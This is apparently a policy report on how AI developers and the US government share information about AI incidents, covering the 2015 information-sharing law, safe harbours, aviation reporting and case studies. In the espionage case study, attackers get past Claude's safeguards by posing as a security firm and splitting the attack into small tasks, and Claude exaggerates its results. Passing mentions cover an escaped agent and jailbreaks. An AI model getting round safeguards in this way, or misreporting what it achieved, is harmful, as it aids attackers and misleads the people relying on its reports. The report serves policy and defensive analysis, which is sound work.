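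The Act's protection for reporting dangerous test results can be arbitrary. A developer has full protection when reporting a web browser flaw that its model found, but none when reporting that the model gave useful advice on making a virus more contagious, because that advice doesn't threaten a computer. Reporting a trick that gets a model to answer questions about pathogens is also unprotected. The trick defeats a safeguard, but a "security control" under the Act has to protect a computer system or its information, and this safeguard protects people. Reporting a trick that lets an attacker take over somebody's AI agent would probably be protected.

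The report on the escaped agent is partly covered because the definition of a cybersecurity threat doesn't require a human attacker or malice, so an unauthorised login counts whoever or whatever performs it. Background information can also qualify if others need it to understand the method. The admission that the team had known about the internet connection for a month probably doesn't qualify, because nobody needs it to recognise or block the attack. Yet it may be what other developers most need to hear, since it would prompt them to ask how long they have left their own known problems unfixed. The Act seems to protect the technical details of an AI incident fairly well, but it gives little protection to an explanation of how people let the incident happen.

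Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat information, is more optimistic about the law's existing wording. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that it covers much of what AI needs, though he still wants Congress to update it, for instance to cover distillation attacks. A good argument may be enough when lawyers have a week to review the question, but a company that has to decide overnight whether to share information needs clearer wording.

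### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress gave the 2015 Act a life of ten years, and since those ran out it has agreed only on short extensions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress restored it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026, which also covered the period since the first expiry |
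| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to December 11, 2026 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second four days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), notes that the February extension was retroactive, so it protected companies that had shared information while the Act had lapsed, though they couldn't have counted on that at the time. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) describes the latest extension, which left the Act with only days to run at the start of December 2026.

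Hardly anyone in Congress opposes renewal itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension unless it limits officials' contacts with social media companies, because he believes CISA used such contacts to suppress speech. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version doesn't. A change of committee leaders could alter the prospects for a longer renewal in 2027. An AI channel that relied on the Act today would depend on a law that Congress has twice allowed to expire because of an unrelated dispute.

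### Did sharing fall?

Supporters of the Act predicted that information sharing would collapse if it expired. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer who estimated that expiry would cut the flow of cyber threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that exchanges between companies, and even the market for some security services, might collapse without the Act's explicit permissions.

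The little evidence from the lapses doesn't show a sharp decline in sharing. In October 2026 Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His opinion carries some weight because he co-wrote the CNAS article, which argued that sharing would decline sharply without the Act. But his members are security companies that share information as part of their business, so they would probably be the last to stop. Nexus' *CISO Survival Guide* (2025) says that many people reported slower or interrupted flows after the first expiry, but it comes from a security vendor's website and is weak evidence for the size of any fall.

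No published count settles the matter. The figures for Automated Indicator Sharing stop at the end of 2024, and one large contributor can change them so much that a fall in late 2025 would have been hard to interpret. CISA was also losing staff, and Daniel attributed the drop he noticed in the agency's alerts to lower staffing and funding.

Even a good count would reveal little about the effect of a permanent expiry, because companies knew during both lapses that Congress would probably revive the Act. Many already had sharing agreements, and as one law firm noted on Mondaq, expiry didn't necessarily rule out sharing. The forecast of 80 to 90 percent now looks much too high for a short lapse, and the effect of a long one is still unknown.

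The evidence for the Act's benefits is also weaker than its supporters suggest. GAO's favourable review didn't measure the Act's effect on attacks. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecoms networks. But the FBI official it quotes praised telecoms companies for inviting FBI teams in to help, which is different from sending threat indicators, and the companies might have done so without the Act. CNAS describes a case from May 2000, when a financial-sector information-sharing centre knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. The centre may have feared lawsuits, or it may have lacked an obvious person to call.

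### The end of CIPAC

Companies also lost a forum for private talks with the government in early 2025, when DHS disbanded the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). Officials and infrastructure companies had been able to meet under CIPAC since 2006. Groups that advise the federal government must normally hold open meetings and keep public records, but CIPAC was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness privately.

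More than a year passed before DHS established a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. The name is short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. Under the official notice, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director. The think tank FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) notes that ANCHOR-CI arrived while Chinese hackers were seeking lasting access to American infrastructure. An opinion piece in CyberScoop welcomed it as proof that the government had learned it needs everyone to take part.

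Critics complain that ANCHOR-CI lacks protection equivalent to CIPAC's. CIPAC's exemption kept meetings closed, but it didn't stop anyone from suing a company over an incident discussed there. The 2015 Act wouldn't fill that gap for a company that first described an incident aloud in a council meeting, because the company wouldn't have reported it through CISA's feed, form or email address. An AI developer invited to an ANCHOR-CI council should therefore ask whether outsiders can get the minutes and, separately, whether a plaintiff can use what its engineers say.

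### Are antitrust fears real?

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, tried to calm these fears with a joint statement that antitrust is not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Sharing the signature of a malicious file, for example, doesn't help companies raise prices. On this view, the exemption in the 2015 Act merely confirmed that companies were already safe.

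Companies can reply that the two agencies' policy statement doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. A cautious lawyer might also worry that five AI developers with most of a market look more like a cartel than several thousand banks do, whatever they discuss.

I think the fear is exaggerated for a plain technical warning and reasonable for some of the other things an AI channel might carry.

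The 2015 Act leaves the ban on exchanging "information regarding future competitive planning" in place. If a developer tells its rivals that it is delaying a release for three weeks because the model turned out to be good at breaking into banks, it gives them a useful safety warning but also reveals its competitive plans. If all five developers then agreed to hold back similar models, they would be limiting what customers can buy, which is open to challenge under antitrust law. Even threatening to exclude a member that shares nothing could create legal problems, because the Act doesn't permit boycotts and the excluded developer might call its exclusion one.

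Developers can reduce the antitrust risk without waiting for Congress. They can pass warnings through a coordinator that removes release dates, or ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, or do both. The department gave the electricity industry a favourable letter for cybersecurity sharing in 2000. A favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would make suing much less attractive to them.

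### The case for a safe harbour, and against it

Congress could close many of these gaps by passing a safe harbour for reports of AI incidents. The best argument for one is that plaintiffs would lose less than they seem to. If fear of a lawsuit stops a developer from writing a candid report, plaintiffs have no report to use and nobody else learns from the incident.

Opponents answer that liability gives companies a reason to be careful. A developer that could escape all claims by filing a form would have less reason to disconnect its test environment from the internet, and it might rush to report its worst failures to shield itself from lawsuits. Victims might also never be told. The company whose server the agent entered can't change its passwords, let alone sue, if only the developer and an official sworn to confidentiality know about the break-in. This is a bigger worry with AI than with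 most products, because a person harmed by an AI agent may not know that one was involved.

Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different promises. A promise that covers the incident would shield negligence, but one that covers only the report needn't. Under the second kind, which resembles CIRCIA's, the company whose server was entered couldn't read the engineer's report to a jury, but it could still demand the month-old emails about the internet connection and question the people who wrote them. It could do this only if it knew about the incident, so the developer should have to notify identifiable victims promptly as a condition of protection. The 2015 Act has no such condition. It leaves other reporting duties in place, including those in state and EU law, but creates no duty to warn anyone.

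It is unclear how much more candid companies would be under a safe harbour. The evidence that legal fear suppresses reports comes largely from companies and their lawyers, who would benefit from protection whether or not they reported more. That uncertainty favours the narrow version of the safe harbour, which would do little harm to victims if it achieved nothing.

### What aviation did

The usual model for a safe harbour is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

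The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts contact them if they need more detail. The analysts then remove the identifying information and put the account in a public database. NASA has received about two million reports.

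The protection has two parts. FAA rules forbid the agency from using a report sent to NASA in an enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will also waive the fine or suspension, but only under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it didn't show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
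- The FAA hasn't found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Even then, the FAA can put the violation on the person's record, and the waiver doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. So the system people cite in favour of immunity gives rather little of it, and pilots report anyway. That is encouraging for a narrow safe harbour for AI, but such a safe harbour would leave out many of the events developers worry about most, since an AI incident that hurt somebody would be the equivalent of an accident.

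The system's effect on safety is hard to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The number of reports can't show how common a problem is either, since pilots choose what to send. But the database has given airlines and investigators many accounts of near-misses they would probably never have heard of otherwise.

Part of the success of NASA's aviation reporting system may not carry over to AI. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller has probably seen it on radar, so the pilot has good reason to file a report that can protect against a penalty that may well be coming. An AI developer is often the only one that knows its agent misbehaved. If it expects nobody else to find out, a promise of leniency gives it little reason to report. A safe harbour for AI would therefore work better alongside audits or reports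 from outsiders that make discovery likely.

NASA also protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. An engineer who saw the escaped agent's logs resembles the pilot in some ways more than the developer does, and might be willing to tell a neutral body about a near-miss that the developer preferred to keep quiet. But anonymity offers only weak protection when there are so few developers, so the engineer would need protection from an employer as well as from a regulator.

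## Case reports: AI misuse and model theft

AI developers have already dealt with some of the events that a standing channel is meant for. Most of the published accounts come from a few of these developers. The accounts describe the attackers in detail but are vague about whom the developer called and when.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used the model against about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent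 of the work. The group got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

As CNAS points out, Anthropic's own monitoring caught the campaign. A victim might have noticed an intruder, but only the developer could see that the same accounts were attacking many other organisations.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign had spread. It banned accounts as it found them, told authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It has not said which authorities and partners it told, on which day it first contacted them, or whether it also warned the targets that were not breached. It told the public on November 13, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

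Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. A developer that relied on the model's transcripts alone could therefore tell an organisation it had lost data when it hadn't. The victim's own records are usually the best check, so a warning should include a phone number for someone who can compare the developer's evidence with those records.

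The public account also contained a mistake. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, and the next day corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A security team that set its alarms by the first figure would have missed the attack. This error went uncorrected through two months of preparation, so a warning written overnight will probably contain worse ones. A coordinator should keep a list of everyone who received a warning so that corrections reach the same people.

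The full report explains the attackers' method but lists no internet addresses or file signatures that other organisations could look for in their logs. Anthropic may have shared these privately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes such details for several later cases.

### Misuse that a single developer can't see

In November 2025, Google's security researchers reported finding malware that contacted general-purpose AI models while it was running and used them to write malicious functions on demand. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that this was the first known case of its kind (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

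Ukraine's national CERT had already described one of the programs that July, after finding it in emails to government officials. That program got its commands from an open-weight model made by Alibaba, which it reached through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models. Alibaba had no reason to see the requests, and they probably looked like ordinary traffic to Hugging Face. The first useful warning therefore came from a government body close to the victims. An AI channel also needs to carry warnings from governments to companies, both those that train models and those that host them.

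A fraud that Anthropic broke up in 2026 used several developers' models. The operators ran dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. Claude sent roughly 2.4 million messages in two weeks, while other companies' models suggested replies for hired workers and produced pictures. Each of Claude's conversations looked like a normal role-play, and the suggested replies presumably looked even more ordinary to the company whose model wrote them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI developers involved. It also gave Apple and Google evidence that the apps were built to fool their app-store reviewers. Anthropic did this without a standing channel that covered every recipient, and it doesn't say how long it took.

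### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Some of the developers have a formal arrangement for warning one another. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to the most advanced models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In June 2026, Meserole listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

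The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | Examples the Forum gives | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data | The false story that the spies told Claude |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their routes into a model and technical traces of them | The fake accounts that the same spies might open with another developer |
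| Capabilities of concern | Skill at hacking or at developing weapons, and the ability to act autonomously | A test in which a model breaks into widely used software |

The dating fraud doesn't fit any of these well, since nobody broke into a model and the models showed no alarming new skill. Anthropic still told the other developers, but it would have had to rely on ordinary contacts and its own lawyers' judgement.

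The agreement is deliberately narrow. The information shared under it is supposed to help members manage serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, and says the system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. But it hasn't explained publicly what a member may do with a rival's report, such as whether it may train its own model on a jailbreak the rival sent or show the report to an intelligence agency. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so protection from an outsider's lawsuit would have to come from a law such as the 2015 Act.

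The Frontier Model Forum published its first results in February 2026. Its *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

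This is decent evidence that six rivals can exchange sensitive material for a year without the arrangement collapsing. The update contains no numbers or cases, so nobody outside the Forum can tell whether every member contributed or one company sent nearly everything. It also omits how quickly warnings arrived and what recipients changed because of them. The Forum could publish much of this without naming anyone, such as the number of urgent warnings, the median time before a member acted on one, and the share that contained information new to the recipients.

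### How far government is included

The Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it a mandate to set up a secure way of sharing information among industry, civil society and government, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's 2025 agreement includes only its member firms. In its February 2026 update, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other AI companies first and to build further channels with governments "as needed".

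Officials also hear from developers separately, through voluntary arrangements that many companies have with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. An agency could therefore receive one company's account of an attack without learning that two rivals had reported the same attacker to the Forum. Combining these accounts currently depends on a member choosing to pass them on.

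Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. This is sensible, though the Forum runs one of the channels that would benefit. Meserole also asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could obtain information a company had volunteered to an agency. Those clarifications would help a new channel just as much.

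### Cooperation against distillation

The best-known use of the Forum's network is against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that, by early April, the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such campaigns.

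Developers have a good technical reason to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that picking out distillation from legitimate requests was like looking for needles in an enormous haystack, and that sharing among developers could help. The Chinese companies reach American models largely through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that identifies one of these services can therefore help its rivals defend against several distillers at once without revealing anything about its own model.

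Attackers also move between developers. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Anthropic model and another American developer's leading model because they thought these had weaker safeguards. A warning at that point would have helped the second developer. Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence from its cases with industry partners where appropriate.

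Neither the Forum nor the three companies have published results from this cooperation, and the little evidence available isn't encouraging. Between May and July 2026, after the cooperation had begun, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had reported for three other companies in February. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Sharing hasn't stopped distillation, though there might have been even more without it.

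Distillation is also about the easiest subject for rivals to cooperate on, because all three companies lose money when somebody copies their models, and a company that reports an attack looks like a victim. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that concern for intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about AI risks from governments and the public. Toner favoured measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor misuse.

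### The government's part in the distillation cases

According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised in April that the White House would work with American AI companies to identify distillation campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish the offenders. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named six Chinese companies and urged AI developers, cloud platforms and services that resell model access to compare their observations.

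It is encouraging that three agencies with different jobs agreed on one document. But it came about seven months after the developers' disclosures in February, when Anthropic had already named three of the six companies. The agencies may have told the developers more in private.

Some of the dates in the warning can't be right. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies probably conflated several generations of DeepSeek's models. A developer that searched its logs for the stated period would look in the wrong months, though the error doesn't undermine the main accusation. Engineers who knew the release dates could have caught the mistake in a few minutes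 if they had seen a draft.

### Stolen weights

Weight theft is a different emergency from distillation because the thief has the model itself and can run it privately with its safeguards removed. A company that distils a model gets only an imitation, and it needs weeks or months of access to the original, during which the developer can interrupt the distillation.

There seems to be no public case of spies or criminals stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The clearest losses have been leaks by people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In early 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of a model that Mistral had supplied. Neither model was especially dangerous, but the developers could do almost nothing once the copies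 had spread.

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI either, according to the New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024.

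OpenAI may have been right that the hacker did not work for a foreign government, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. The FBI and the intelligence agencies are much better placed than a software company to know whether somebody works for a foreign government. If a developer calls them only after concluding that one is involved, it has to make that difficult judgement without their help. A channel could address this by asking developers to report any intrusion that reaches staff discussions of unreleased models, whoever seems to be responsible.

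### What companies choose to publish

The OpenAI break-in became public because somebody talked to a newspaper, but most case reports exist because a company decided to write them. This limits what anyone can learn from them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it has described only a small fraction of its cases at length. It warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found.

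The published cases can't show how common misuse is or which developer has the most of it. A company that investigates carefully and publishes often will look worse than one that does neither. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing, and a company has little reason to describe a case in which it noticed the signs but reported them too late. The reports also leave out the agencies' side. A developer that needs an agency's goodwill is unlikely to publish that an official ignored its warning for a week.

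The same problem affects the most systematic attempt to check whether companies share information with governments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with governments and each other. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

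Sharing with government was one of the 30 tests. A company scored 1 if its published documents showed that it had done this and 0 if they didn't. A developer that gave an agency a confidential warning every week but never mentioned it publicly would therefore score 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not be free to disclose what they have told governments. The test is useful for checking whether a company has shown the public that it shares, but officials can't use it to judge whether the channel works.

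The six highest-scoring companies were the six Forum members. This may mean that membership encourages good behaviour, but two of the 30 tests covered participation in a sharing forum, which gave members an advantage. The scores also predate the March 2025 agreement, so they don't measure its effect. The average score for the security of model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored 0. Some of them may protect their weights well without disclosing how, while others, such as Meta, publish many of their weights anyway.

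Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include public reports on how each company has met them. For an incident channel, a confidential record that an auditor can inspect, with only totals made public, might work better. The totals would also include the unpublicized weekly warnings.

### An invented theft: the first 72 hours

No published case shows a developer and a government handling a serious theft of model weights, so the following example is invented. Suppose an alarm goes off at a developer at 1 a.m. on a Saturday. Over six nights, someone using the account of an engineer on holiday has sent 900 gigabytes from the store that holds an unreleased model's weights. The files went to a server the thief had rented from an American hosting company. The complete weights take up 1,200 gigabytes, and the transfer is still running.

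The night staff have to decide whether to cut the connection. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while, and cutting the connection will alert the thief. But the last quarter of the weights is about to leave, and an incomplete copy may be nearly useless. The developer and the FBI could agree in advance that night staff may always stop weights from leaving without asking anyone, so that the transfer doesn't continue while somebody tries to reach an executive.

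The first phone call should go to the FBI, because the thief could move or erase the files on the rented server at any moment. The developer can only ask the hosting company for help, but a federal agency can require the host to preserve its records for 90 days while investigators seek a court order. A duty agent who has met the developer's security chief and knows what weights are could send that request within minutes, while one who has never heard of the developer might reasonably spend an hour checking that the call is genuine. A short email to CISA, drafted in advance, should go out just before the call to keep the 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits.

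The three main agencies would have different jobs.

| Agency | What it could do | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate the thief and get records from the hosting company | The server's address, the times of the transfers and a contact who can explain them |
| CISA | Help close the way in and warn other organisations that may be exposed | Technical traces of the break-in |
| NSA | Search foreign intelligence for signs of the thief or the stolen files | The same address, the file names and a short description of the model |

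If the developer has to brief each agency separately, the same two or three engineers will spend Saturday morning repeating themselves. A joint call at a fixed time would avoid this, provided the agencies had already agreed who would run it.

Meanwhile the engineers need to preserve evidence. The storage system deletes its access logs after a week, so the record of the first night will disappear early on Monday unless somebody stops the deletion. The engineers also have to copy the memory of the affected machines before anyone restarts them, because a restart would erase it. A tired engineer could easily restart a machine as a precaution, so a one-page checklist agreed with the FBI would help. They should coordinate by phone, ideally from a paper list of private numbers, since an intruder with an employee's account may be reading the company's messages.

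By morning the developer should warn its rivals, because the same thief may be inside their systems too. The first message needs only to give the address of the rented server and say that the intruder used an employee's account to copy large files. It doesn't have to name the model. The Forum's agreement should cover this warning in its threats category, but the developer should also warn companies outside the Forum. Those companies may never send a warning in return, but their weights could do just as much harm if stolen.

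The FBI might ask the developer to wait, in case a leak alerts the thief. Both sides have a reasonable case, and they should settle the question before an incident. They could agree that warnings go out to one named person at each developer within six hours unless the FBI gives a specific reason for delay, and that any delay ends after another six hours unless a senior official renews it. In this example, a rival checks its logs at noon and finds that one of its own machines contacted the same server on Thursday. It has lost nothing yet, and it closes the account the intruder was using.

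On Sunday officials ask what the model could help somebody do, what hardware it needs, and whether the thief could run it with a quarter of the weights missing. The developer's test results may run to hundreds of pages, so a two-page summary, written in advance for every model whose theft would be serious, would save most of a day. The developer also needs to protect its own products, because someone who holds the weights can look for jailbreaks in private, with no risk of a ban, and some of these may work on related models that the public uses.

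Early on Tuesday, 72 hours after the alarm, the hosting company's records showed that the thief had moved 600 gigabytes abroad by the previous Thursday night. Nobody can recover that data. The other 300 gigabytes were still on the rented server when the FBI's request arrived, and the hosting company locked the server before the thief returned.

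## Dangerous capability discoveries and classified information

A dangerous capability discovery is much harder to identify and date than a theft of model weights, after which the developer knows what happened and can usually work out when. In an invented example, testers ask a half-trained model to break into a copy of the software that runs a water company's pumps. The model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, while last year's model succeeded in none. If the two models were equally skilled, chance alone would give all three successes to the new one about one time in nine, so the testers may not have found any increase in capability. Then a colleague gives the model better tools, and it succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts.

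Nobody has attacked a water company, so there is no victim to help and no intruder to trace. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is little use, because it isn't clear when the 72 hours began. The finding is also uncertain. A real water company has staff who might notice a break-in, so the model may be less dangerous than the test suggests, but with still better tools it might reach 18 of 20 next month.

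Publishing a finding that a model can design pathogens could make things worse, because criminals would learn which model to use and spies would learn which one to steal. Software maintainers can usually describe a flaw in public once people have installed the fix, but nobody can issue a fix for a model's ability to design pathogens.

Experts can also disagree about whether a given demonstration matters. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, apparently because of a jailbreak for one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

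### The 2024 proposal for early warning

In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed handling such findings through a system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They adapted it from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately before telling the public. A dual-use capability can serve both attack and defence. For example, a model that can break into a water system can also show the water company what to repair.

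The system would work like this:

1. A finder obtains evidence of a dangerous capability. Finders include the developer's own testers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government staff.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. The report covers the tests, their results and any planned safeguards. It leaves out the model's design, its training data and the training methods, which a spy or a rival might want.
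3. The coordinator judges how serious the finding is and sends it to the agency that leads on that type of risk. The proposal suggested CISA for hacking, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons and the Energy Department for nuclear ones.
4. The lead agency checks the result and brings in the defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the danger. These might be other agencies, rival developers, cloud providers or companies that make DNA to order.
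5. The defenders act before the capability becomes widely known. If the risk is very large, the president and the National Security Council take over.

All this depends on having time to act, which requires that hostile groups either don't yet know about the capability or have no access to a model that has it.

The proposed coordinator would have 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year. It would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten developers, at a cost of $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Its total cost would be lower than that of Automated Indicator Sharing.

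The proposal included an example in which a developer finds, partway through training, that its model has become far better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security and prepares safeguards. Federal agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in several industries, and the companies fix them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

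This is a useful picture of what a channel could do, but it is optimistic about the repairs. The PHP maintainers needed 71 days to fix one serious flaw, even with people working on it full time. A small water company might have no security staff. Even if the coordinator sent an accurate warning within a day, much of the equipment could still be unchanged a year later.

Hacking is the easiest case for the proposal because defenders can use the same skills as attackers. The proposal's second example is a tool that designs workable viruses. In the scenario, agencies respond by improving the screening of DNA orders and developing vaccines, but they have only 6 to 12 months before many other people can build a similar tool.

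### Four gaps, then and now

The researchers interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and other organisations, and revised their plan as they went. Many complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Interviews like these are better at revealing obstacles than at showing whether a proposed system would work. The researchers identified four gaps, some of which have since narrowed.

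| Gap | Problem in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests were unreliable, and nobody had agreed which results were dangerous | Government staff test some models before release, but the official test for hacking skill is secret |
| Reporting | Companies feared leaks and legal trouble, and outside researchers had no obvious office to contact | The main federal duty to report test results has ended |
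| Coordination | No federal office had the staff and authority to sort reports and pass them on | A new clearinghouse handles software flaws, which leaves out biology |
| Defence | Nobody clearly owned some newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously | A Department of War official is designing a process for incidents, which may not cover discoveries |

The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than almost any existing model had used, had to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order relied on a power in the Defense Production Act that officials had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The 2024 proposal warned that this power might not support a permanent reporting system and recommended that Congress pass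 a dedicated law. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Companies can still report voluntarily, but their legal protection is patchy. The 2015 Act probably doesn't cover a finding about pathogen design, so a developer that volunteers one has to rely on whatever the agency promises in a contract.

### Government testing before release

Much of the federal government's knowledge about unreleased models now comes from testing agreements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated the original two to match the Trump administration's priorities. Testing under the new agreements will take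 place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models by agreement with developers. Anthropic says that before it released Fable 5, the institute, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards.

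A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more dangerous capabilities than one that hardly looks. If reporting a finding delays release, voluntary reporting lets the careless developer release its product first. Government testing of every leading model helps because it can find what the careless developer missed, provided that developer has agreed to the tests.

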